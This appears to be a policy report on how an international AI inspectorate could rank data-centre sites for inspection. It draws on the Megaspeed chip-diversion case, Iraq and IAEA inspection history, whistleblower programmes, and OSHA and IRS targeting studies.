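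The Singaporean account also illustrates how hard it is to reconcile records across borders. Police could not rely on the companies' own declarations, so they needed records from the servers' places of origin and destination. They sought information from Supermicro, a US server maker, and say it cooperated only to a limited extent. They then asked US authorities for help several times from July 2025 and say they received little. If two friendly governments investigating the same company couldn't easily exchange a seller's records, an inspectorate could not count on states to provide them voluntarily, so the agreement would need to require it.

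### The blacklisting and the company's census

The case attracted wide attention in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job over his personal ties to Alice Huang, who is not a relative. On 12 November Megaspeed announced that it had hired a US law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and check its compliance (The New Indian Express, *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). The company also said it had cooperated with US inspections. By 13 November Malaysia had opened its own investigation into whether Speedmatrix's imports had left the country.

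The US joint statement followed a few days later. The Justice Department's website dates it 17 November, while Evertiq gives 16 November. The statement confirmed the criminal investigation but did not accuse Megaspeed of diverting chips, referring only to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

On 23 November BIS filed a rule, with a publication date of 25 November, that added Megaspeed and six other entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, the US trade blacklist. Some reports date the listing to 24 November. The listed companies now need a licence for any item under US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse one. BIS gave as its reason the "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). It did not say in the rule that diversion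 had happened. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), a Reuters report, goes further, describing Megaspeed as a company that US authorities allege has diverted chips.

More direct evidence may be emerging. On 27 November, TechSpot's *Nvidia's newest Blackwell servers have turned up in a Shanghai data center* (2026) reported that, according to filings, a Shanghai facility tied to Megaspeed's founder had Blackwell servers. If the filings are accurate, restricted chips reached China, but they did not necessarily come from Megaspeed's imports. Investigators could check this by comparing the serial numbers of the hardware in Shanghai with those of the hardware Nvidia's partners shipped to Megaspeed.

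A thorough census could answer the main question, but Megaspeed has published no result so far. A total alone would not be enough, because a company could include borrowed chips or count the same chips at two sites. The law firm would need to match serial numbers against the sellers' records and check all locations at about the same time. The firm also works for Megaspeed, so US investigators would probably want to repeat at least part of the count. Some chips may have moved for legitimate reasons in the meantime. Tom's Hardware reports that a data-centre company owned by Bain Capital has removed Megaspeed as a tenant, so any equipment there would have had to go elsewhere.

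### What the visits could settle

The volume of purchases seems to have first drawn inspectors' attention. It led to the September 2024 visit, more than a year before Bloomberg published its comparison of imports with chips on site. Tom's Hardware reports that US officials noticed a mismatch between imports and the capacity of Megaspeed's disclosed data centres, but does not give a date. Even at the H100's IT power per GPU, 136,000 GPUs would need nearly 200 MW, so officials could have compared imports with capacity without entering a building.

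Megaspeed had other warning signs, including an opaque owner and little public presence. Aaron Bartnick, a technology security official in the Biden administration, told the New York Times that the company raised "many red flags". Nvidia said there were none and that its own review had found no Chinese shareholders. Megaspeed's large, fast purchases were a useful warning sign because they appeared in trade records, whatever anyone concluded about its owners.

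The September visit could establish that chips had reached Malaysia and that some were not yet running, but not where the chips would be a month later. Repeated visits would have helped, because the number of unopened boxes should fall as installation proceeds if the operator is honest. A visitor could also have recorded serial numbers from the boxes and looked for the same chips later. It is not known whether BIS did either.

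The June 2025 check was less useful for tracing the missing chips. It probably took place in Singapore, since Singaporean officers were involved, and most of the hardware had gone to Malaysia and Indonesia. Agents could interview the chief executive and perhaps examine documents, but they could not count the GPUs in those two countries.

Nvidia's visits covered more of the relevant places, including warehouses. But Nvidia had sold the chips through its partners, and a finding of diversion would embarrass it. It has not published a count, and outsiders can't check its statements, though they may be entirely true.

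Even a successful count would not stay reliable for long, because chips can be moved after inspectors leave. Tom's Hardware describes smuggling cases in which companies removed accelerators from servers after an inspection. It also reports an accusation that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits before the chips were moved elsewhere. These reports are partly allegations, but the weakness is real. Inspectors can reduce it by returning at short notice with a list of the serial numbers they saw last time.

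### How US officials choose whom to check

BIS carries out end-use checks, in which US officials visit to confirm that exported goods are at the location and with the party named in the licence. It can carry out these checks before granting a licence, to see whether a buyer is genuine, or after shipment, as it did at Megaspeed in June 2025.

Unlike the OPCW, BIS publishes no formula for choosing whom to visit. The two Megaspeed visits suggest that it selects companies based on trade data and suspicion rather than at random. Officials went to Malaysia because of Megaspeed's purchases, and the June check followed from an open investigation.

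US officials generally need the cooperation of the company and the host government to carry out a check. But preventing a check is a ground under US export rules for adding a buyer to the Entity List, which can cut off its access to US goods. An AI agreement could treat refusal of a routine inspection similarly, although it would need a procedure for hearing the operator's explanation.

Chip sellers do some checks themselves. Fortune, citing The Information, reported that in late 2024 Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell to verify that customers in Southeast Asia still had the servers they had bought. Such audits could reach more sites than a small government agency could, but the companies doing them also want to keep the customers they are checking.

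The Justice Department says prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations of alleged semiconductor smuggling under the Trump administration. To judge from those cases how well US targeting works, researchers would also need to know how many checks found nothing wrong and what officials would have found at buyers they never suspected.

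## Intelligence, whistleblowers and tips

Trade records drew officials' attention to Megaspeed because it bought its chips openly. A state planning a secret data centre would try to leave no such records, and an operator can misuse the chips at a declared site without buying any more. In either case the best evidence may come from spies, or from employees who report a violation or contradict their employer in an interview. But some of these people will be mistaken or lying, and an inspectorate often can't tell which ones before it visits.

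### Who would know about a violation

Large AI projects involve many potential informants. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out most of the people who build and run the data centres. For an undeclared site, potential informants also include construction crews, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and electricity, and the office workers who handle the purchases. Efforts to hide a site better can involve even more people. For example, a state could build a data centre under water to hide it from satellites, but few companies have experience of building one, and their staff would know about it.

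If each of 287 people has an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one reports it is 94%. If the state needs only 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. If it keeps all 287 but vets them until each has only a 0.1% chance of reporting, the chance is 25%. Colleagues share loyalties and fears, so their decisions aren't actually independent, but a small, carefully chosen group is clearly much safer for a violator. Baker and colleagues add that automation could shrink the group further, although people may still have to build and maintain the data centres.

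Employees can also reveal what the chips at a declared site are doing, which inspectors can't learn from a chip count or an electricity meter. A researcher who worked on a forbidden training run would know that the operator's logs were false.

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the suspected state's cooperation. Scher and Thiergart suggest using human sources, analysis of the power grid and hacking. Open sources, such as news reports, social media posts and suppliers' public statements, can also reveal where someone is building. Baker and colleagues treat open sources as a supplement, because a careful violator can avoid them.

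### How much confidence researchers have in each source

| Source | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Ready to use, but effectiveness unclear | Likely to be effective; feasible within a year | Quick to set up, but too unreliable to carry an agreement |
| Interviews | Simple, but dependent on whether people can lie undetected | Likely to be effective; feasible within a year | As for whistleblowers |
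| National intelligence | Possible without cooperation, but effectiveness unclear and findings hard for others to verify | Could help find undisclosed sites | Makes incomplete declarations riskier, but can't verify rules on computation |

The three reports disagree mostly about whistleblowers and interviews. All accept that states could set up such programmes quickly. Scher and Thiergart also expect them to work, citing strong precedent, but none of the reports gives a detection rate. Scher and Thiergart say whistleblowers could also reveal secret data centres, although they would rely mainly on chip tracking.

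Harack and colleagues argue that even very capable spies could not reliably follow every computation in a rival's data centres, which is a good reason not to rely on intelligence alone to verify an agreement. This limit matters less for choosing sites, because the inspectorate needs only a lead good enough to justify a visit.

### Making it safe for employees to talk

An encrypted website would not protect an employee whose government can watch the room or tamper with the computer. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that employees make routine visits to a nearby office that the inspectorate secures. All visits would be the same length, so that the employer couldn't identify a whistleblower by how long they stayed. Scher and Thiergart would also offer whistleblowers asylum and hold interviews in neutral locations.

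During a visit, employees could read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work and say whether those parts are accurate. This could produce useful evidence from people who don't know they have any. For example, an engineer whose team used 8,000 accelerators might not know until then that the operator had declared 5,000. To protect trade secrets, the inspectorate and the operator would agree in advance on which subjects could be discussed.

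The inspectorate could not interview every employee, since TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000. If it interviewed a sample at every large site, it could prioritise sites where several people independently contradicted the site's declaration. One contradiction would be weaker evidence, because honest employees misremember numbers or know only part of a project.

Financial rewards might persuade more people to come forward. Baker and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Its rewards are 10% to 30% of the fines that a tip helps bring about. But rewards also encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for accusations that can be confirmed independently.

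### What tips led to in Iraq

The UN inspections in Iraq are the best-documented test of intelligence tips. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and longer-range missiles. A body called UNSCOM inspected the country until 1998. Its successor, UNMOVIC, led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, began inspections on 27 November 2002 and left on 18 March 2003, two days before the US-led invasion.

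UNMOVIC made more than 730 inspections at 411 sites, according to *Blix Says U.N. Weapons Inspections "Produced Little" Prior to War* (Aita, 2003). By Blix's count, governments suggested about 100 sites and UNMOVIC had time to visit about 30, none of which had weapons of mass destruction. By January, inspectors had visited 13 sites that US and British agencies considered major concerns, and they had reported no signs of revived weapons work, according to the Associated Press' *Inspectors have covered CIA's sites of 'concern'*.

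In February 2003 Blix told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that only three of the sites named in tips had produced any result, by his own account in the report of the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war. A 2004 IAEA article quotes him as saying the finds were nuclear documents, missile boosters and empty chemical warheads. He later said that inspectors had found the warheads without a tip, at a site Iraq had declared. The hit rate was 10% with the warheads included and 7% without them.

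The British tips did better. They covered 19 sites, of which UNMOVIC visited seven, partly examined one and surveyed another with ground-penetrating radar. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the office of Britain's intelligence chief reported in February 2003 that these tips had led to two of UNMOVIC's three finds in more than 550 inspections. That is two finds at nine sites, or 22%, compared with one find in about 540 other inspections. Three finds are too few for a precise comparison, but the British tips had a far higher hit rate than the inspectors' other ways of choosing sites.

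They also didn't help find the weapons that Britain believed Iraq had. Blix later complained that British officials were proud of "four hits out of ten" without asking what the hits were. An AI inspectorate should record whether each find confirms the tip that led to it. If a tip about a secret training run leads inspectors to 50 unregistered chips, they have found a violation but haven't confirmed the tip.

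The visits that found nothing were also informative. If one in ten of the suggested sites had held weapons, the chance of finding none in 30 visits would have been about 4%, assuming the 30 sites were typical and nobody had moved the weapons first. Inspectors arrived without notice and saw no convincing evidence that Iraq knew they were coming. Blix told Blair that his faith in the intelligence had weakened, but Blair replied that the intelligence was clear. British intelligence wanted to continue the visits, expecting either a find or a refusal of entry, but most visits produced neither.

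Iraq had destroyed its weapons in 1991, mostly without inviting inspectors. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) concluded that more time would have let inspectors visit every suspected site and find no such weapons. Because there were no weapons to find, any rule for selecting sites would have had a hit rate of zero.

Interviews did little to correct the mistake. UNMOVIC held perhaps fewer than ten on its own terms, with no Iraqi official or tape recorder present, and Blix assumed there was a hidden recorder anyway. Many interviewees wanted an official in the room so they could prove they had said nothing wrong. The United States suggested taking scientists abroad with up to a dozen relatives each. Blix doubted this would help, since the Iraqi government could still punish whoever stayed behind.

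Inside information had been much more valuable in the 1990s. Iraq initially denied having a biological weapons programme. UNSCOM inspectors noticed suspicious details at its facilities, such as fresh paint, but could not prove anything. By 1995 they were closing in on the programme. The breakthrough came that year, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected to Jordan and admitted that the programme had existed. His defection led inspectors to evidence at a chicken farm.

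### How spying damaged the inspectorate

The Security Council created UNMOVIC in December 1999, partly because of a scandal over its predecessor UNSCOM's links with intelligence agencies. Earlier that year, the press had reported that some UNSCOM inspectors had also been working for intelligence services, particularly those of the United States. UNSCOM's teams had travelled through a US base in Bahrain, where they attended briefings before and after inspections. Blix did not know how often inspectors had done both jobs, but the reports discredited the whole organisation. UNMOVIC's staff had to work under UN contracts.

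The scandal gave Iraq a good argument for keeping inspectors out, though it was not the only reason Iraq had none for almost four years. They had left in December 1998, just before US and British air strikes.

Blix moved the transit base to Cyprus and made it a rule that intelligence agencies could suggest sites, but inspectors would not collect information for them. In practice, UNMOVIC probably told an agency whether its tip had led to anything, which Blix considered reasonable. An AI inspectorate would need a rule at least as strict, because its staff would visit buildings that contain valuable trade secrets.

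### Information from states at the nuclear agency

Until the early 1990s, IAEA inspectors could visit only places that a state had declared. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme led to a new agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. The IAEA doesn't spy, but its statute invites member states to pass on information they think would help. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than on its own.

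Intelligence and tips are most persuasive when they fit what inspectors have found themselves. In 1992 the IAEA's analysis of samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. US satellite images also showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect the sites and showed its board the images. North Korea refused the inspection, and announced the next month that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

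A biased source can also be right. In August 2002 an exile group that wanted to overthrow Iran's government revealed secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. IAEA inspectors confirmed that the sites existed and later found that Iran had failed to report importing and processing uranium. If the agency had dismissed the group because of its motives, it would have missed a real violation.

Some states share what they know too late. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007. It was April 2008 before the IAEA received US intelligence that the building had been a reactor, and by then Syria had cleared the site. The agency took until 2011 to conclude that the building had very likely been a reactor.

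The IAEA has also exposed a forgery. Before the Iraq war, several governments had documents that appeared to describe an Iraqi contract to buy uranium from Niger. When the IAEA finally obtained a copy, it concluded in less than a day, by Blix's account, that the documents were fake. (A British review later found that Britain had other sources for its claim about Niger and did not have the documents when it made its assessment.) The IAEA could not have done this check with only a written summary of the contract, so an inspectorate should ask for the documents behind a tip whenever it can.

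Iran's case shows how long a dispute over secret evidence can take to resolve. From 2005 the IAEA received documents describing apparent work on a nuclear warhead. Iran called them forgeries, and the agency could not give Iran copies of many of them because the states that supplied them had not agreed. By 2011 the IAEA had compared the documents with information from more than ten states and with its own findings, and judged them credible overall. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to nuclear weapons until the end of 2003. Member states still disagree about how far such information should shape the agency's general approach to a country (covered in a later section).

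### Handling a tip

An AI inspectorate could combine these lessons in a fixed procedure:

1. Receive the tip through a channel that the accused state can't monitor. Whistleblowers could use the routine office visits, and intelligence agencies could deliver their tips to a small unit of the inspectorate's own staff.
2. Record who supplied it in a restricted file, and give everyone else only a code number. The file should include how the source knows, what the source might gain, and whether the supplier has seen the original evidence or is repeating another agency's report.
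3. Corroborate it with independent evidence, such as sales records, electricity use or recent images. If a tip describes a hidden 20 MW data centre in a warehouse, a new substation beside it would support the claim, while a grid connection of 0.5 MW would count against it.
4. Decide whether it changes the site's priority. The inspectorate should make this decision itself, and write down the reasons before the visit.
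5. Report back to the supplier only on whether inspectors found what the tip described. The inspectorate should keep a record of each supplier's results, including the visits that found nothing.

The second step guards against counting one source twice. Suppose 1% of sites are in violation, and a site in violation is ten times as likely to be the subject of a tip as a compliant one. A single tip raises the probability of a violation to about 9%, and two independent tips raise it to about 50%. But if two agencies are passing on the same defector's report, the probability is still about 9%.

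The fourth step is easier for declared sites, because even an uncorroborated tip could modestly raise their chance of a routine inspection. For ambiguous evidence, Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then conducting a focused investigation, and then using more intrusive checks if needed. In extreme cases, the inspectorate could demand that the suspected state turn off some of its chips during the investigation. Another state could also request a challenge inspection if it is willing to make the accusation itself.

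An inspection can expose a source even if nobody mentions one. If only four people know about a hidden server hall and inspectors walk straight to it, the operator can narrow its search for the source to those four. Inspectors could instead tour the whole building, or visit several other sites in the same week. The evening before an inspection in Iraq, UNMOVIC told its official escorts when and where to meet, but not where the inspectors were going. Waiting for the site to come up in a routine draw would protect the source even better, but the operator could move the chips in the meantime.

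### Evidence the accused can't see

A secret tip may justify visiting a site, but it is a poor basis for accusing a state. In 2002 an UNMOVIC inspector brought Blix seemingly very convincing evidence that Iraq still had anthrax. Part of it relied on a CIA document that the agency would not show them. Blix remained suspicious but refused to state that the anthrax existed. An AI inspectorate could adopt the same standard. It could use secret information to help choose which sites to visit, but base any finding of a violation on evidence that its own inspectors have checked and the operator can respond to.

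Tips would skew the choice of sites, because states with large intelligence services would supply most of them, and mostly about their rivals. Baker and colleagues suggest that weaker states could rely on stronger ones. In an agreement that included the United States and China, for example, other members might trust each of the two to watch the other. This arrangement would be less useful for detecting violations in a country that neither watched closely, or that both preferred to ignore. An inspectorate therefore shouldn't treat a lack of tips about a site as evidence of compliance.

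Using several suppliers can also make intelligence gathering easier for the inspected state to accept. Iraq resisted American U-2 spy flights over its territory until UNMOVIC proposed adding French and Russian aircraft and German drones. Blix thought Iraq found an international operation less humiliating, even though the U-2s would still fly.

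## Combining the signals into a ranking

For a single site, an inspectorate may hold a chip count, a power estimate, an ownership record, an unexplained gap in deliveries and an unconfirmed tip. It has to turn them into one place on a list, with the most valuable visits at the top. A simple rule for the value of a visit is:

priority = probability of a violation × consequence × chance that a visit would reveal it

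The last term can reverse the order of two sites. In the earlier comparison, the large data centre ranked above the small one, with 500 expected H100-equivalents in violation against 200. Suppose the worry at the large site is a forbidden training run disguised as ordinary work, which inspectors would recognise 20% of the time. At the small site the worry is missing chips, which a count would reveal 90% of the time. Multiplying by these chances gives priorities of 100 and 180, so the small site goes first. If one visit would take much longer than the other, the inspectorate should also divide each site's priority by the inspector-days its visit needs.

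The timing of a visit also affects what it can reveal. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the design of data centres, including on site during construction, to make sure they have no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. Inspectors can do this more easily before the walls are finished, so a building site may deserve a visit before any accelerators are installed.

### Points, tiers, triggers and probabilities

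A points formula, such as the OPCW's A15 score, gives each indicator a value, then adds or multiplies the values. States can check the arithmetic, which makes a formula easy to defend. But the result is only a rank, so a chemical plant that scores 1,176 is not seven times as likely to break the rules as one that scores 168.

A tiered system sorts sites into a few classes, usually by size, and sets how often inspectors visit each class. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes inspecting only the largest clusters of chips, and suggests that inspectors there could examine randomly chosen chips or racks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the three chemical schedules as a precedent for matching inspections to risk. It also cites New START, a US–Russian nuclear treaty that allowed 18 inspections a year.

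*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed tiers in a draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Its 16-chip threshold for monitoring does not help an inspectorate choose among sites, because nearly every site worth visiting exceeds it. Scher and colleagues would instead give inspectors ongoing access to the chips, at least at first.

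The limits on training runs are more useful for ranking, because they imply how large a site must be to reach them in a given time. If each H100 runs at half its peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, 1,000 of them would reach 10^24 operations in 23 days, while 16 would need about four years. An inspectorate could put in its top tier every site that could finish a banned run within three months, which on these assumptions means sites with about 260 H100s or more.

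Tiers should depend on accelerators rather than the size of the building. Scher and Thiergart point out that a rule covering all data centres above 5 MW, for example, would include sites that run governments' classified networks and many with no AI chips. They cite a 2024 estimate that AI used less than 20% of data centres' power, a share that has probably risen since.

Automatic triggers prompt a visit whenever a measurement crosses a set limit. The clearest AI example is the proposal that Andersson Sundén and colleagues published at Uppsala University in June 2026. Its main layer is a monitoring network that would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud service use, along with any measurements that operators volunteer. Anomalies in these data would trigger visits. The proposal also includes a tier of routine visits to the largest sites.

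The Uppsala researchers drew on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties, in which international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. This is a good reason to expect an AI inspectorate to rely on remote monitoring, but it is not evidence that anomalies in computing data would indicate violations. The researchers leave open how to calibrate the triggers, which may be the hardest part. If errors were independent, a monthly check that wrongly flagged 5% of compliant sites would flag 46% of them at least once a year. Keeping the yearly figure at 5% would require a monthly rate of about 0.4%.

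An inspectorate could also estimate each site's probability of a violation by starting from the base rate and updating it with every signal. Of the four methods, only this one directly produces the first term of the priority rule, but it requires the inspectorate to know how often each signal appears at violating and compliant sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight AI proposals into categories. Seven proposals include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, but none of the categories covers how to choose which sites to inspect.

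### Fifty visits to 1,000 sites

Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 declared sites are in violation, and that inspectors recognise every violation they see but can make only 50 visits a year. If they choose sites at random, they will find 0.5 violations a year on average.

A flag that fires for 60% of violators and 5% of compliant sites would mark about 55 sites, of which 6 are violators. Fifty visits to marked sites would find about 5.4 violations, nearly eleven times as many as fifty random visits. The flag would miss the other four violators.

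The same flag would overload a system of automatic triggers, because 55 sites would trigger a visit and inspectors can make only 50 visits. If inspectors also routinely visited a top tier of the 20 largest sites every year, regardless of flags, they would have 30 visits left and would find about 3.4 violations in all. Finding two fewer violations could still be sensible if the largest sites are where a violation would be disastrous.

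The probability method is easiest to follow in odds. Before any signal, the odds that a site is in violation are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. The flag is 12 times as common among violators as among compliant sites (60% divided by 5%), so it multiplies the odds by 12. Odds of 12 to 99 are a probability of 11%, which matches the 6 violators among 55 flagged sites. The lack of a flag multiplies the odds by 40/95 and lowers the probability from 1% to 0.4%.

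A points formula can do the same calculation if each point represents a doubling of the odds. The flag then adds 3.6 points, its absence subtracts 1.2, and a site needs 6.6 points to have an even chance of being in violation. An inspectorate could publish a short table of points that states can add up by hand, and still know what probability each total represents.

### When two signals have the same cause

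Multiplying the odds once for each signal is correct only if the signals are independent both among violators and among compliant sites. Within each group, the presence of one signal must not make another more likely. Many of the indicators discussed so far would not be independent, because fast growth alone can trigger several of them.

A second flag might also fire for 60% of violators and 5% of compliant sites. If the two flags are independent, a site with both has odds of 144 to 99, or a 59% chance, of being in violation. But if they are strongly correlated, so that once the first has fired the second also fires for 90% of violators and 75% of compliant sites, the chance is 13%. An inspectorate that assumed independence would still estimate 59%.

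| Relation between the flags | Sites with both flags | Violators among them | True chance of a violation | Violations found in 50 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.1 | 3.6 | 59% | 5.7 |
| Strongly correlated | 42.5 | 5.4 | 13% | 5.7 |
| Always fire together | 55.5 | 6.0 | 11% | 5.4 |

The last column assumes that inspectors visit the sites with both flags first and then those with one. Its values hardly change, because sites with two flags belong at the top of the list whether or not the flags are independent. With this many visits, a mistake about independence makes little difference as long as these two flags are the only evidence.

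It matters much more when the inspectorate compares these sites with others or acts on the probability itself. Suppose an operator has failed to explain a gap in its chip records, which multiplies the odds of a violation by 40 and brings the probability to 29%. The inspectorate would rank that operator's site below every site with two flags, though it is more than twice as likely as they are to be in violation. Or suppose the agreement requires an automatic inspection whenever the estimate is above 50%. The inspectorate would plan for six such inspections a year but have to make 42, and 37 of the operators inspected would be innocent.

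An inspectorate can check whether two flags are independent without visiting any sites, by counting how many sites have both. Nearly all sites are compliant, so this count mainly reflects how the flags behave at compliant sites. If the flags were independent, about six of the 1,000 sites would have both, so a count of 42 would be a clear sign that they are not. The inspectorate could then group signals that share a cause and use only the strongest in each group. This loses some information, but it avoids having to estimate how every pair of signals interacts.

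### Evidence from US workplace inspections

The best evidence that better targeting can improve inspections comes from domestic regulators. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners oversee about 8 million workplaces and visit fewer than 1% of them each year. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied an OSHA programme that selected some workplaces for inspection at random.

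Each year, OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries about their injuries. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. Each local office entered the number of workplaces it could inspect, and software drew that many at random from its list. Because the draw was random, Johnson and colleagues could compare 6,977 cases in which a workplace was drawn from the 2001 to 2010 lists with 9,164 in which it was not.

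They found that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries, over five years. They valued this at about $125,000, roughly 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, is more cautious in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. Under the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, being randomly chosen for inspection reduced injuries by 3%, and chance alone would produce a result this strong about 7% of the time. Among workplaces that inspectors visited, the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries. This estimate covers one year less and doesn't adjust for OSHA's later inspections of 24% of the workplaces that weren't chosen, so the true effect is probably between the two estimates.

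To test other ways of targeting, the researchers trained one machine-learning model to predict how many injuries each workplace would have without an inspection, and another to predict how many an inspection would prevent. The inputs included past injuries, working hours, industry, location and earlier inspections. They repeatedly trained the models on a random half of the lottery cases and tested them on the other half, then estimated how many injuries OSHA would have prevented if it had used the models to target the same number of inspections.

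According to results quoted in Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), choosing the workplaces with the most past injuries would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries as OSHA's programme did. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have prevented 2.1 times as many, and choosing those where an inspection would help most would have prevented 2.2 times as many. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, by the same researchers, puts the potential gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade. The benefits were similar when the researchers trained the models only on the 2001–2006 lists and applied them to 2007–2010, so the gain doesn't depend on information unavailable to OSHA at the time.

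Most of the gain came from the simplest rule, which ranked workplaces by their average number of injuries over four years. OSHA had been using the injury rate from two years earlier, and one bad accident can distort a single year's rate. Averaging over four years removes much of that noise. Ranking by the number of injuries instead of the rate per worker probably helped too, since it favours large workplaces, which have more injuries to prevent. Machine learning added little, and an inspected government will find a four-year average much easier to accept than a model nobody can explain.

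These are estimates, because OSHA never used the alternative rules, but they rest on a real lottery. Employers have to report injuries whether or not an inspector comes, so the researchers could check their predictions at workplaces that nobody had visited. An AI inspectorate would lack this advantage, because an operator that breaks an AI agreement will not report it.

Self-reported data caused problems even for OSHA. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that selecting firms by injury rates alone sends inspectors to many that comply fully, and away from those whose rates are low because they report inaccurately. A 2012 audit by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General, *OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting Program Has Limitations on Targeting and Inspecting High-Risk Worksites*, found that the programme left out some of the highest-risk industries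 and worksites.

The current programme partly addresses the first criticism. According to Fisher Phillips' *OSHA's Updated Site-Specific Targeting Inspection Plan Just Took Effect* (2025), OSHA's list now includes workplaces with high or rising injury rates, a random sample of those that failed to report, and some with low rates, to check that their figures are accurate. An AI inspectorate could copy this by setting aside some visits for operators that file late or incomplete declarations, and for some whose declarations look perfect.

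### Learning only from the sites inspectors visit

After a few years, an inspectorate will want to adjust its score using what its inspectors have found. But it will have results only from the sites its old score selected. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the same problem in bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns how that person would have behaved if released.

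Suppose an inspectorate believes new cloud companies are the riskiest operators, visits only them, and finds a few violations. If it then revises its risk score and treats the sites it never visited as compliant, the score will put even more weight on a company's age. If it leaves those sites out, it has no basis for estimating the risk at established companies. Either way, an established company that is breaking the rules can stay at the bottom of the list indefinitely.

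Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, examined this mathematically for insurers that choose which claims to investigate. They proved that the usual formula for updating a probability stays correct even when past results determine which claims the insurer investigates next. But an insurer that always investigates the most suspicious claims may never see the cases that would correct its model. In their simulations, an insurer using this strategy could fail to learn the true weights of the risk factors, however long it continued. Insurers that drew claims at random, with chances proportional to the estimated probability of fraud, appeared to learn the weights correctly. Revelas and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, general conditions for learning the correct weights.

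The proof assumes that selection depends only on information in the model. If inspectors visit a site because of a secret tip and the data omit the tip, the score will attribute any violation they find to the site's other features, such as its size or owner. An inspectorate should therefore record that a tip existed, even if only a few staff may know its contents.

Tax data give an idea of how much is lost by selecting at random. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year, in addition to its targeted audits, and trains its main risk score only on the random ones. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) used random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different selection rules. Each rule could choose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, and the results became available to it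 a year later.

| Selection rule | Unpaid tax found | Average error in estimated under-reporting | Spread of that estimate between runs | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| 10% random, the rest highest predicted | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| Weighted draw | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |

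Targeting every audit found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random selection, but gave an inaccurate estimate of total unreported tax. Making a tenth of the audits random cut that error by more than half and reduced the unpaid tax found by about 5%, a difference within the margin of error.

The weighted draw groups returns by predicted risk, selects more often from the riskier groups and chooses at random within each. Because each return's chance of selection is known, analysts can correct for the targeting by giving more weight to returns that were less likely to be selected. If an AI inspectorate chose sites this way, an inspected site that had a 2% chance of selection would count as 50 sites in the estimate. Such estimates are right on average, but any single one can be far off. The OPCW's pools resemble this method closely enough that an AI inspectorate using similar pools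 could make the same correction.

An AI inspectorate would learn much less from random visits than the IRS does, because it would make fewer of them and violations would be rarer. In the 1,000-site example, suppose inspectors make 45 visits to flagged sites and 5 to the 945 sites without a flag. They find 4.9 violations a year instead of 5.4. Over ten years, they have only a 19% chance of finding any of the four violators that the flag misses. If the flag missed 50 violators instead, the same visits would have a 93% chance of finding at least one. A small share of random visits can therefore reveal that the score misses many violators, but not that it misses a few.

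### Starting with almost no data

A new AI inspectorate would have no past inspections to learn from. Henderson and colleagues started their simulated tax agency with two years of random audits. In the 1,000-site example, two years of random visits would find about one violation, which is far too few to train a score on. Visits guided by the flag would find about 11. Finding no violations would also be weak evidence of compliance, because even if nearly 60 of the 1,000 sites were in violation, 50 random visits would have a one-in-twenty chance of finding none.

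The inspectorate could, however, estimate each flag's false-positive rate from the first round of declarations. If violations are rare, a flag marks almost the same share of all sites as of compliant ones. In the example, the flag marks 5.5% of all sites and 5% of compliant sites. The inspectorate could then drop any flag that marks half the sites.

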